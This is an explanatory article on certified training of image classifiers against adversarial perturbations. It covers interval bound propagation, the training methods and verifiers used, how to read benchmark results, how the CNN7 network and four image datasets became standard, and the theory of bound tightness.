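# Standard network architectures and datasets in certified training benchmarks

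## What certified training is and what its benchmarks measure

Certified training is a group of methods for training neural networks, in practice mostly image classifiers, so that a computer program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input do not change the network's prediction. These changes are called adversarial perturbations. An attacker adjusts the pixels of an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Researchers have proposed many defences without such a proof, but stronger attacks broke most of them, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) recount in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. A proof covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no known attack would find.

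That size is the perturbation radius, written ε. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. An altered image x′ is a permitted version of x if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so papers often write ε as a fraction such as 2/255, which lets each value shift by up to two steps. The permitted images fill a box with one dimension per pixel value. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the box has 3,072 dimensions and contains far too many points to test one at a time.

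### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy, also called natural or clean accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack fails to change the prediction. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce), and moves the image back into the box whenever a step leaves it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. Some papers report verified error instead, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

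Certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, because an image that a verifier has proved safe has no harmful perturbation for an attack to find. An image that survives an attack may still be unsafe, because the attack can miss a harmful perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which PGD failed at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations found one that makes the network classify the eight as a two.

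The true share of robust images therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the adversarial accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) re-ran the main certified training methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network trained with MTL-IBP reached a standard accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41% at ε = 2/255. Between 64.41% and 67.69% of the test images are therefore robust. A network from plain adversarial training, which trains on PGD-perturbed images, had a higher standard accuracy (88.67%) and adversarial accuracy (72.41%). Its certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on many of the test images, but nobody can prove it in a practical amount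 of computing time.

Stability is of little use without accuracy. A network that predicted the same class for every image would be perfectly stable, but with ten equally common classes it would score 10% on all three measures. Papers therefore report certified accuracy alongside standard accuracy.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any way to prove something about the whole box. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. CTBench gives a toy example with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and both inputs range over [−1, 1].

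The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. ReLU cuts off the negative part and leaves [0, 2]. Subtracting that from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so y ≥ 0 for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

For real layers it is easier to store each interval as a centre c and a radius r, half its width. A linear layer with weights W and bias b (convolutions are linear too) maps them by

c → Wc + b and r → |W| r,

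where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. In the toy network W is the row (1, 1), the centre is (0, 0) and the radii are (1, 1), so the new centre is 0 and the new radius 2, as before. For ReLU one switches back to lower and upper bounds and applies the function to each. At the end, IBP bounds the score of every wrong class minus the score of the right one. If all those upper bounds are below zero, the image is certified. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

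The absolute values lose precision because they give each neuron its own worst case, even when two neurons depend on the same inputs and cannot both be at their worst together. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b, where the inputs lie in [−2, 2] and the property to prove is y > −5. IBP bounds a and b each within [0, 4], which puts y in [−8, 0], so the proof fails. But a and b are never positive at the same time, so the true minimum of y is −4 and the property holds.

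### Incomplete and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can prove every true one. IBP is sound but incomplete, as the failed proof above illustrates. Tighter incomplete methods track linear relations between neurons instead of intervals alone. They lose precision at unstable neurons, the ReLU units that some permitted inputs switch on and others switch off. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard treatment. When a unit's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier replaces the ReLU curve with the region between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one passes through the origin with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. The area between the lines is the error. A stable neuron is already linear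 over its range, so it adds no error.

Complete verifiers remove the error by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch-and-bound. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one sub-problem with the neuron on and another with it off, and bounds each with an incomplete method. A sub-problem is finished if its bound proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier picks another neuron and splits the sub-problem again. If the search finds an input that violates the property, the property is disproved and the search stops.

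One split is enough to solve Bunel's toy problem. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y is again at least −4. Since y is greater than −5 in both halves, the property is proved.

With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers prune with heuristics. CTBench uses the verifier MN-BaB, which was introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022). MN-BaB bounds several neurons jointly, which takes more computation per case but leaves far fewer cases. A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every image if given unlimited time, but researchers set a time limit per image and count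 the unresolved images as not certified. A published certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

### How the methods form their training loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of a training image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would have to repeat that computation for every image in every round. The methods in the benchmarks differ in how they use two estimates of it: the adversarial loss, which comes from an attack and may be too low, and the verified loss, which is a bound from an incomplete verifier and may be too high.

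**IBP** training computes the usual classification loss on pessimistic output scores, using the interval lower bound for the right class and the upper bound for every other class. Gowal and colleagues mixed this loss with the ordinary one and raised ε slowly from zero, since the bounds are very loose early in training.

**CROWN-IBP**, from Zhang and colleagues, uses IBP to bound the inner layers, then works backwards from the output using linear relaxations (the two-line construction described above). This gives tighter bounds on the final scores than IBP alone, and takes less computation than working backwards from every inner layer as well. During training, the loss can shift gradually from these bounds to plain IBP bounds.

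*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) presents **SABR**, which runs a PGD attack to find a point with high loss, then computes the IBP loss on a small box around that point, inside the full perturbation box. The method approaches adversarial training as λ, the ratio of the small box's radius to the full box's, approaches 0, and it is the same as IBP at λ = 1.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces **TAPS**, which splits the network in two. IBP propagates the box through the first part, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting intervals for the inputs to the second part that maximize the loss. IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. **STAPS** does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

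**MTL-IBP** is the simplest of the newer methods. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

Here L_adv is the adversarial loss, L_ver is the loss from IBP bounds, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses.

IBP and CROWN-IBP minimise a sound upper bound, which the true worst-case loss never exceeds. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP minimise a surrogate that is usually closer to that loss but isn't guaranteed to bound it. The literature calls these methods unsound, but the term applies only to the training loss. A sound verifier still checks the trained network, so the resulting certificates are as valid as any others.

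The trade improves both standard and certified accuracy, at least at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench reports 67.49% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy for IBP, well below MTL-IBP on both. The reason is less clear. In the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues measured how far each surrogate differs from the true worst-case loss on a small three-layer network. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's, and accuracy rose in the same order. De Palma and colleagues disagree that a closer approximation explains the improvement. They found that for SABR and their own methods, it did not reliably produce a better network, and they credit the single adjustable parameter that lets a loss range from adversarial to verified.

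Müller and colleagues note a similar, older puzzle, that among sound methods the loosest bounds tend to train the best networks. They cite work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that tight bounds create. Training also adapts a network to the bound used to train it. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and checked it at ε = 0.3. Verified error was 10.68% under IBP and 65.26% under CROWN, although CROWN's bounds are typically much tighter.

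### Reading a results table

Results tables in this field have a fairly fixed form. The one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has columns for dataset, ε, method, source, standard accuracy and certified accuracy. One row lists CIFAR-10, 2/255, AD-CERT (the paper's own method), 79.21 and 65.08. This means that a network trained with AD-CERT classified 79.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and that for 65.08% of all the test images, a verifier also proved that shifting each pixel value by up to two brightness steps cannot change the answer.

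The same block of the table lists an earlier method, CC-DIST, at 81.55% and 64.60%. Neither method is better on both accuracies. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that settings such as α trade one accuracy against the other, so each row shows only one chosen point on a method's trade-off.

Like the recent papers it follows, CTBench uses the same network, CNN7, in five settings that have become customary. CNN7 has five convolutional and two linear layers. The table below gives CTBench's results for MTL-IBP in each setting, along with the network's standard accuracy after ordinary training.

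| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training: standard (%) | MTL-IBP: standard (%) | MTL-IBP: adversarial (%) | MTL-IBP: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

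The radii are not comparable across datasets. On MNIST, 0.3 is about 76 brightness steps, but the digits stay legible because they are close to pure black and white. The radii used on photographs are far smaller, but training for them lowers standard accuracy far more, by 37 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, is hard for CNN7 even without perturbation.

Each row in a benchmark table describes one set of weights, tested on one set of images against one kind of change. The certificates do not carry over to another network, and each new image requires running the verifier again. Researchers still draw broader lessons from these rows, such as that one method is better than another, or that training with loose bounds works better than training with tight ones. Some of these lessons may not hold for a different network or dataset.

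## How CNN7 and four image datasets became the standard

CNN7 began as a demonstration of scale, though it counts as a small network today. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, which they called small, medium and large. The small one had two convolutional layers and about 8,300 ReLU units, and the medium one had four convolutional layers and about 47,000 units. They took both from earlier work by Wong and colleagues, whose certified training method they wanted to beat. They added the large network themselves, with five convolutional layers and about 230,000 ReLU units, far more than any verified network in the literature at the time. They could not get Wong's method to run on any network larger than the medium one.

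"On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models" argued for IBP on the grounds that it needs little computation, and a large network helped make that case. Any network of that size would have made the same point, whatever its arrangement of filters, but researchers still train the one the paper happened to use.

### From three networks to one

A year later, Zhang and colleagues used the same networks to compare CROWN-IBP with IBP, renaming them DM-small, DM-medium and DM-large. They printed only the DM-large results in their main table because that network, originally used for its size, performed best in every setting.

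The CROWN-IBP paper also reports the best, median and worst verified error across another 18 small and medium networks trained on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, to discourage researchers from hand-tuning a method to a few models. CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP across this wider range too. IBP training did not reliably converge on every network when the loss had no ordinary classification term and ε rose quickly. A benchmark with a single network could miss this failure or make it look universal.

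Better software brought the next change. Until 2020, researchers had to derive and program the linear bounds of methods such as CROWN by hand for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, say this difficulty kept earlier work to simple networks. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from the sequence of operations in any network, much as ordinary deep-learning libraries derive gradients.

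The library's demonstration used a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt, three designs in which some connections skip layers or run in parallel. It also included a plain network called CNN-7+BN. This network has the same filter counts as the large network of 2018, so the choice looks inherited, and the case for the library rests on the other three designs. CNN-7+BN still had the highest certified accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10, though not on Tiny ImageNet.

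BN stands for batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values in each channel to a common mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, these steps are a fixed linear operation that a verifier can merge into the preceding layer, so batch normalisation changes how the network trains without adding units for the verifier to split.

Xu and colleagues applied batch normalisation only after the convolutions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, also added it after the 512-unit linear layer, and later papers adopted this version. They did so to keep more ReLU units active. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every permitted input has an interval of zero width, so IBP training can tighten its bounds by turning units off, which leaves the network fewer working units for telling the classes apart. Batch normalisation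 counteracts this by shifting the intervals back towards zero, where a unit can be on. When Shi and colleagues removed both the shifting and the rescaling from their method, about 91% of the units were permanently off and 7% permanently on. With both in place, the shares were 76% and 21%.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of batch normalisation on accuracy with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging five runs of 160 epochs (passes through the training images). Certified accuracy was 30.6% without batch normalisation, 30.8% with it after the convolutions, and 33.0% with it after the linear layer too. Their other two proposals, a new way of setting the initial weights and two extra penalty terms early in training, together raised it to 34.4%. Adding batch normalisation after the linear layer gained about 2.2 points, and the rest of the method about 1.4. Anyone who compared the new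 method on the new network with old results on the old network would have credited the method with both gains. Shi and colleagues avoided this by retraining IBP and CROWN-IBP on the modified network.

They also trained modified versions of Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, and noted that CNN-7 gave the best results. This is the clearest reason any of these papers gives for preferring CNN-7, but it is based on only three networks, three training methods that all end in IBP, and short training schedules. Their Wide-ResNet for Tiny ImageNet was also only a fifth the size of the one Xu and colleagues had used, because they wanted to save training time.

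Most later papers also used CNN7. The papers that introduced SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP in 2022 and 2023 used it for their main experiments, which made their results comparable with each other and with those of Shi and colleagues. CTBench kept it in 2025. The results table in the 2026 AD-CERT paper has no column for the network, and readers are expected to know which one is meant.

### CNN7 layer by layer

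Each of CNN7's five convolutional layers uses 3×3 filters. A filter computes one number from a patch three pixels wide and three high, across all the channels of the previous layer. It repeats this calculation with the same weights across the whole image, and the results form one channel of the layer's output. A border of zeros around the image keeps the output the same height and width as the input, except where the filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves both.

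The number of weights in a convolution is 3 × 3 × input channels × filters, so the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. The number of ReLU units equals the number of output values, which is 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 for the same layer on a CIFAR-10 image. The table applies these rules to the whole network.

| Layer | Weights | ReLU units, CIFAR-10 | ReLU units, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
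| Convolution, 64 filters | 1,728 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 36,864 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 73,728 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 147,456 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Convolution, 128 filters (stride 2 on Tiny ImageNet) | 147,456 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Linear, 512 units | 16,777,216 | 512 | 512 |
| Linear, one output per class | 5,120 (10 classes) or 102,400 (200 classes) | none | none |
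| Total | 17,189,568 or 17,286,848 | 229,888 | 819,712 |

Biases and batch normalisation add about 3,000 more parameters on CIFAR-10. The totals agree with the 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden units that Gowal and colleagues reported for their large network.

The first linear layer holds about 16.8 million weights, or 98% of the network's total, because it connects each of the 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 values from the last convolution to each of its 512 units. The five convolutions have 0.41 million weights in total. The first linear layer accounts for only 11% of the roughly 151 million multiplications the network performs on a CIFAR-10 image, because it uses each weight once per image, while a convolution reuses its weights at every position.

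Tiny ImageNet images are twice as wide and high, so the same network would pass 131,072 values to the linear layer, which would then need 67 million weights. Doubling the stride of the last convolution brings the number of values back to 32,768, so the weight count barely changes. The earlier layers still work at the higher resolution, which increases the number of ReLU units by a factor of 3.6, to about 820,000. On MNIST, whose images are smaller and have one grey channel, the network has about 13.3 million weights and 176,000 ReLU units.

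The wide linear layer also has a large effect on IBP's bounds. Shi and colleagues calculated the factor by which the average interval widens from one layer to the next in an untrained network without batch normalisation. With the default initial weights in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, this factor is about ¼√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. It is 6 for the second convolution, where n is 576, and 45 for the wide linear layer, where n is 32,768. The factors from the second convolution to the linear layer multiply to more than 100,000. Shi and colleagues' new initial weights reduce the factor to 1 at every layer.

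### In what sense the network is small

CNN7 has more weights than ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier from 2015 with about 11.7 million. The WideResNet that Gowal and colleagues trained on downscaled ImageNet had 8 million weights, fewer than half as many as CNN7, but it had 1.8 million ReLU units, almost eight times as many as CNN7 has on CIFAR-10. The number of units matters more for verification, because a complete verifier may have to split each one. A network with fewer weights can therefore be harder to verify.

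CNN7 is also shallow, and each output of its convolutions depends on only a small part of the image. This patch is 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 5×5 in the second, 7×7 in the third, 11×11 in the fourth and 15×15 in the fifth. The largest patch covers about a fifth of the area of a CIFAR-10 image but only about a twentieth of a Tiny ImageNet image, because doubling the last stride for Tiny ImageNet does not enlarge the patch. Only the linear layers can combine evidence from opposite sides of the image, whereas deeper networks do much of this in their convolutions.

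Some experiments use variants of this design. The number in a name such as CNN5 or CNN9 is the total number of convolutional and linear layers, while "narrow" and "wide" mean fewer or more filters per layer. The names do not describe a network completely. The medium network of 2018 has seven layers like CNN7, four convolutional and three linear, but only 1.2 million weights.

Changing the width of CNN7 affects its number of weights much more than changing its depth. Removing the last two convolutions on CIFAR-10 leaves a five-layer network with 98% of the weights and 71% of the ReLU units. Adding two more convolutions with 128 filters gives a nine-layer network with 2% more weights and 29% more units. Halving the width of every layer except the output leaves half the units but only a quarter of the weights, because the large linear layer has half as many inputs and outputs.

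### The four datasets

The customary order of the datasets runs from easy to hard.

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million |

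Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled **MNIST** in the 1990s to compare methods of recognising handwriting. They mixed two collections of digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, so that the training and test images would come from the same kinds of writers. Certified training has used MNIST from the beginning. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues certified two-layer networks on it, and Gowal and colleagues' comparison table already lists MNIST results from three other groups.

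**CIFAR-10** came from the University of Toronto in 2009. Alex Krizhevsky, with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, had students label a small part of a collection of 80 million tiny images from the web. He was studying how networks learn features from unlabelled images and needed labelled ones to test those features. The ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Wong and colleagues reported certified results on CIFAR-10 before the IBP paper appeared, including results at radius 8/255, one of the two radii still in use.

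The staff of CS231n, Stanford's course on neural networks for computer vision, created **Tiny ImageNet** for a course competition. They took 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shrank the pictures to 64×64 pixels. Papers usually cite Le and Yang (2015) for the dataset, which is a report on a student project. Shi and colleagues downloaded the images from the course website.

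Because the dataset was made for a competition, the organisers kept the labels of its 10,000 test images to themselves. Certified training papers therefore report results on the 10,000 validation images, which researchers normally use to choose settings. Researchers who want to tune a method without looking at the images used for the final score have to set aside part of the training set.

Xu and colleagues brought Tiny ImageNet into certified training in 2020, with IBP and with their own tighter bounds. The number of classes had been the obstacle to using tighter bounds, because CROWN-IBP bounds the gap between the right class and each wrong one separately, so it needs more time and memory as the number of classes grows. Xu and colleagues instead treated the loss as the network's only output and bounded that one number, a technique they named loss fusion. Without it, training CNN-7 on Tiny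 ImageNet took 4,344 seconds per epoch, and their four graphics cards could hold only 12 images at once. Loss fusion raised the batch to 600 images and cut the time to 98 seconds per epoch.

The first two papers to use the dataset prepared its images differently. Xu and colleagues cropped every image to 56×56 pixels and tested on the centre of each validation image. Shi and colleagues padded their cropped training images back to 64×64 and tested on whole images. Since the crop leaves out nearly a quarter of the pixels, their scores are not strictly comparable, even at the same radius.

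**Downscaled ImageNet** keeps all 1,000 classes of the version of ImageNet that most researchers use. Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter published it in 2017 in three sizes: 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 pixels. They wanted a dataset with the variety of ImageNet that needed little enough compute for trying out training settings, as people did with CIFAR-10. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224×224 pixels, which have about twelve times as many values as the 64×64 version. The last step of the customary sequence, from Tiny ImageNet to the 64×64 version, multiplies the number of classes by five and the number of training images by about thirteen, while the resolution stays the same.

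Certified training reached downscaled ImageNet in 2018, two years before it reached Tiny ImageNet. The amount of computation IBP needs hardly depends on the number of classes, so Gowal and colleagues could include all 1,000. They trained their WideResNet on 64×64 images at a radius of 1/255 and certified it on 10,000 validation images with IBP bounds alone, because a complete verifier was too slow. Xu and colleagues also used a WideResNet for their ImageNet experiment, so the earliest results on the hardest dataset come from WideResNets, not CNN7.

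### Which settings survived

Early papers also used other datasets and radii. Gowal and colleagues tested SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, at a radius of 0.01, and MNIST at 0.2 and 0.4 as well as 0.1 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues added CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and tested a network on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in MNIST's format. As late as 2021, Shi and colleagues used 0.4 as their main radius on MNIST.

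CTBench includes none of these extra settings. Its four MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings were already in the 2018 paper by Gowal and colleagues, and its Tiny ImageNet setting comes from Xu and colleagues. CTBench also omits Downscaled ImageNet, although that dataset has the longest record in certified training of any with more than ten classes.

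## What theory predicts about depth, width and dataset size

Theorists have studied how the precision of IBP's bounds depends on a network's depth and width, and how many weights a network needs to fit a large dataset and still be stable. Most of their proofs concern networks much simpler than CNN7, and none of the papers that made CNN7 the standard derived its shape from theory.

### Propagation tightness

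Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the precision of IBP with a ratio they call propagation tightness. Take the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs, and divide its radius by the radius of the box that IBP computes:

τ = exact radius / IBP radius

A tightness of 1 means that IBP loses nothing. A value near 0 means that its bounds are far too wide.

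The ratio is easiest to compute for a network without ReLUs, whose layers are just matrices W₁, W₂ and so on up to W_L. If every input has radius ε, the radii of the outputs are the row sums of these matrices:

exact: |W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices before taking the absolute values of the entries, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

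With W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1], the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds them. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is 2x₁, which has an exact radius of 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a radius of 2ε and adds the two radii to get 4ε, so the tightness is 1/2.

Another layer can make this worse. Inserting [[1, 1], [0, −1]] between the two layers changes the values entering the last layer to 2x₁ and x₂ − x₁. Their sum is x₁ + x₂, which still has an exact radius of 2ε. IBP adds the two values' radii, 4ε and 2ε, to get 6ε, so the tightness falls to 1/3. The loss can also compound when a layer is repeated. If W₂ follows one or two copies of W₁, the tightness is 1/2, but it falls to 1/4 with three or four copies and 1/8 with five or six.

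Tightness can equal 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. The example fails this condition because x₂ reaches the output along one positive and one negative path. Mao and colleagues show that when two layers meeting this condition combine into a d × d matrix with no zero entries, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. With d = 512, only 1,023 of the 262,144 signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as a reason IBP training lowers standard accuracy.

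### Depth and width before training

An untrained network has random weights, so its average tightness follows from probability theory. For two linear layers with d hidden units between them, Mao and colleagues derive

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Two hidden units give 0.79 and 500 give 0.056. The reason is that each exact radius comes from a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the sum grows like √d. IBP adds the absolute values, and its total grows like d.

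Depth has a much stronger effect. In a network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d units, tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. For hidden layers of 512 units, this limit is about 0.003 with five layers, 0.00017 with seven and 0.000009 with nine. The scale of the random weights does not appear in the formula because it affects both radii equally. The initial weights that Shi and colleagues designed keep IBP's intervals from widening, but do not make them tighter relative to the exact ones.

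These proofs assume linear layers and independent, normally distributed weights with a mean of zero. A convolution violates the independence assumption because it uses the same weights at every position. The formulas also compare average radii instead of averaging the tightness of individual networks.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. Close to a given image, each ReLU stays on or off, so the network is linear once the inactive units are removed. On a small three-layer network trained on MNIST, local tightness was within 0.5% of the true tightness for radii up to 0.05, and 2.2% off at 0.1. In a wide two-layer network with random weights, ReLUs raise tightness by a factor of √2, since about half the units are off and fewer paths are left to cancel. A simulation with two-layer convolutional networks gave a factor of 1.42, almost exactly √2, even though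 these networks break the independence assumption.

### What IBP training changes

Mao and colleagues also prove, under stricter conditions, that IBP training raises tightness. They show that a small gradient step never lowers tightness if it reduces the extra loss that comes from propagating a box through the network instead of a single image.

The theorem again concerns linear networks, and it assumes that every input-output pair has the same tightness. It also requires the exact radii to respond much less than IBP's radii to changes in the weights, by an amount that depends on the network. For example, if inputs of radius 1 produce outputs with an exact radius of up to 10, the relative response must be less than about 5% of IBP's. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary part of the loss, which may change tightness in the opposite direction.

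Measurements support the conclusion better than these conditions do. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, the tightness of its IBP bounds was 0.001 after adversarial training with PGD and 0.803 after IBP training, and standard accuracy was 81.2% with PGD and 63.0% with IBP. At 8/255, tightness was 0.007 with PGD and 0.977 with IBP. SABR, which propagates a smaller box than IBP, reached a tightness of only 0.182 at 2/255 but a higher certified accuracy, 57.7% against 51.3% for IBP. A verifier such as MN-BaB can evidently certify many images on a network with quite loose IBP bounds.

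Width lowers tightness at the start of training, but another theorem in the same paper suggests that a trained network needs width. If images with d pixel values vary in only k independent directions, a linear layer with k units can encode each image without loss, and a second layer can reconstruct it exactly. But the same two layers widen a box. If d is large and the directions are random, IBP returns a box about 0.64k times as wide as the original, and even the smallest box that contains all the outputs is about 0.8√k times as wide. For k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer with d units could avoid this widening by copying every value.

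A classifier does not have to restore its input, so this theorem sets no minimum width for CNN7. Based on the theorem and the exponential effect of depth, Mao and colleagues expected wide networks of moderate depth to perform best, and their experiments on trained networks broadly agree.

### Functions that no network makes exact

The tightness of IBP's bounds depends on the network's weights, so a larger network might compute the same function in a way that lets IBP bound it exactly. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no such network exists for some very simple data. Their dataset has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1.

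The function 1 − |x| is one such classifier, and the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes it. When x ranges over [−r, r], IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, r], which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r on the output, while the true minimum is 1 − r. IBP therefore certifies the middle point only for r below 1/2, although the classifier is robust there for every r below 1.

Other networks can get closer to 1, but no network of any size or layout lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. A network that did would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, where its prediction changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network has the same output at two points, IBP's bounds still include that output for some slightly smaller interval between them. Here, that interval lies strictly between −1 and 1, so IBP would have to prove that the output is positive throughout it, which it cannot do because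 its bounds include 0.

They offer this result as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, about 60% when they wrote, and the 95% standard accuracy of ordinary networks. The theorem is too weak to explain the gap, because it rules out certificates at every radius up to the largest possible one, whereas a benchmark fixes a radius in advance. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier positive result that applies to a fixed smaller radius. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, a large enough finite ReLU network can have IBP bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on every box, although nothing guarantees that training would find its weights.

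Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues consider such networks on points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network outputs exactly +1 or −1 at each point. IBP cannot certify 2/α + 5 or more points at radius α, however wide the network is. At half the largest possible radius, this rules out certifying nine or more points. Earlier work that they cite shows that two hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous function with nearly exact bounds. CNN7 has six hidden layers, so these results give no reason to make it deeper.

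Tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. Baader and colleagues show that any monotonic piecewise linear function of one variable can be represented by a network for which IBP is exact. CROWN can also be exact for convex functions, such as |x|, and multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can analyze the two-variable function max(x, y) exactly. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes this maximum. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], then x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the relaxation bounds ReLU(x − y) above by the line (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 when both inputs are 1. The true maximum is 1, and IBP's bound is 2. Extra layers or units cannot make the analysis exact, because near some point where x = y, any ReLU network that computes the maximum reduces to this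 single unit plus a linear part.

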